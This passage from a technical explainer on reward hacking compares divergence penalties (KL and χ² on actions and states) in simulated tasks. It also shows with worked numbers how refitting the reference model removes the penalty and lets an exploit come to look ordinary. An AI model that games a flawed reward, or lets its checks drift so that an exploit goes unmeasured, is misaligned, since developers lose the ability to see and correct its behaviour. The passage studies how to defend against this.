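The table shows the true reward in four simulated tasks, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

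| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ² on states only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
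| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the insulin task, penalising states and actions together recovered 86% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward, while penalising actions alone gave no improvement. In the traffic task, however, penalising states alone did worse than either penalty on actions. These results somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because each result uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a developer would not be able to observe the true reward.

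For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the policy does not influence the prompt. The difference matters for agents that act over many turns, where the divergence is also harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, which reintroduces the weaknesses of classifiers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) counts visits directly where states and actions are discrete.

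### Refitting the reference model

Some training methods update the reference model instead of keeping it fixed, either by adding the policy's own rollouts to its training data or by replacing it with the latest policy. An update can reduce the measured divergence to zero without any change in the policy's behaviour.

Suppose the reference model starts by giving three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, only the third option earns a reward of 1, and β is 1. After each round of training, the developer replaces the reference model with the new policy.

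| Round | Probability of third option | Divergence from previous policy | Divergence from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.15 |

From the third round on, the divergence from the previous policy shrinks while the policy keeps moving away from the demonstrators. Six rounds with a weight of 1 produce the same policy as one round with a weight of 1/6, so frequent refitting gradually removes the penalty.

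When behaviour is continuous, the movement need not slow down. Suppose a robot's running speeds follow a bell curve centred on 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each round raises the average by 0.1. Each round then diverges from the previous one by 0.125 nats. After 20 rounds the robot runs at an average of 3 metres per second, and its divergence from the original demonstrations is 50 nats.

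Refitting the model can also make an exploit look ordinary. Suppose an agent learns from its 500 highest-scoring runs, and one of them contains a trick that earns reward without doing the task. A model refitted to match this frequency would give the trick a log-probability of −6.2 nats. Once half of the runs contain the trick, the log-probability rises to −0.7 nats.

The same thing can happen to a base model unintentionally if a newer version learns from text that earlier models wrote. Later records of Go similarly contain moves that players learned from AlphaGo. To measure drift from the original demonstrators, a researcher needs a reference model fitted before the policy began to influence the data.
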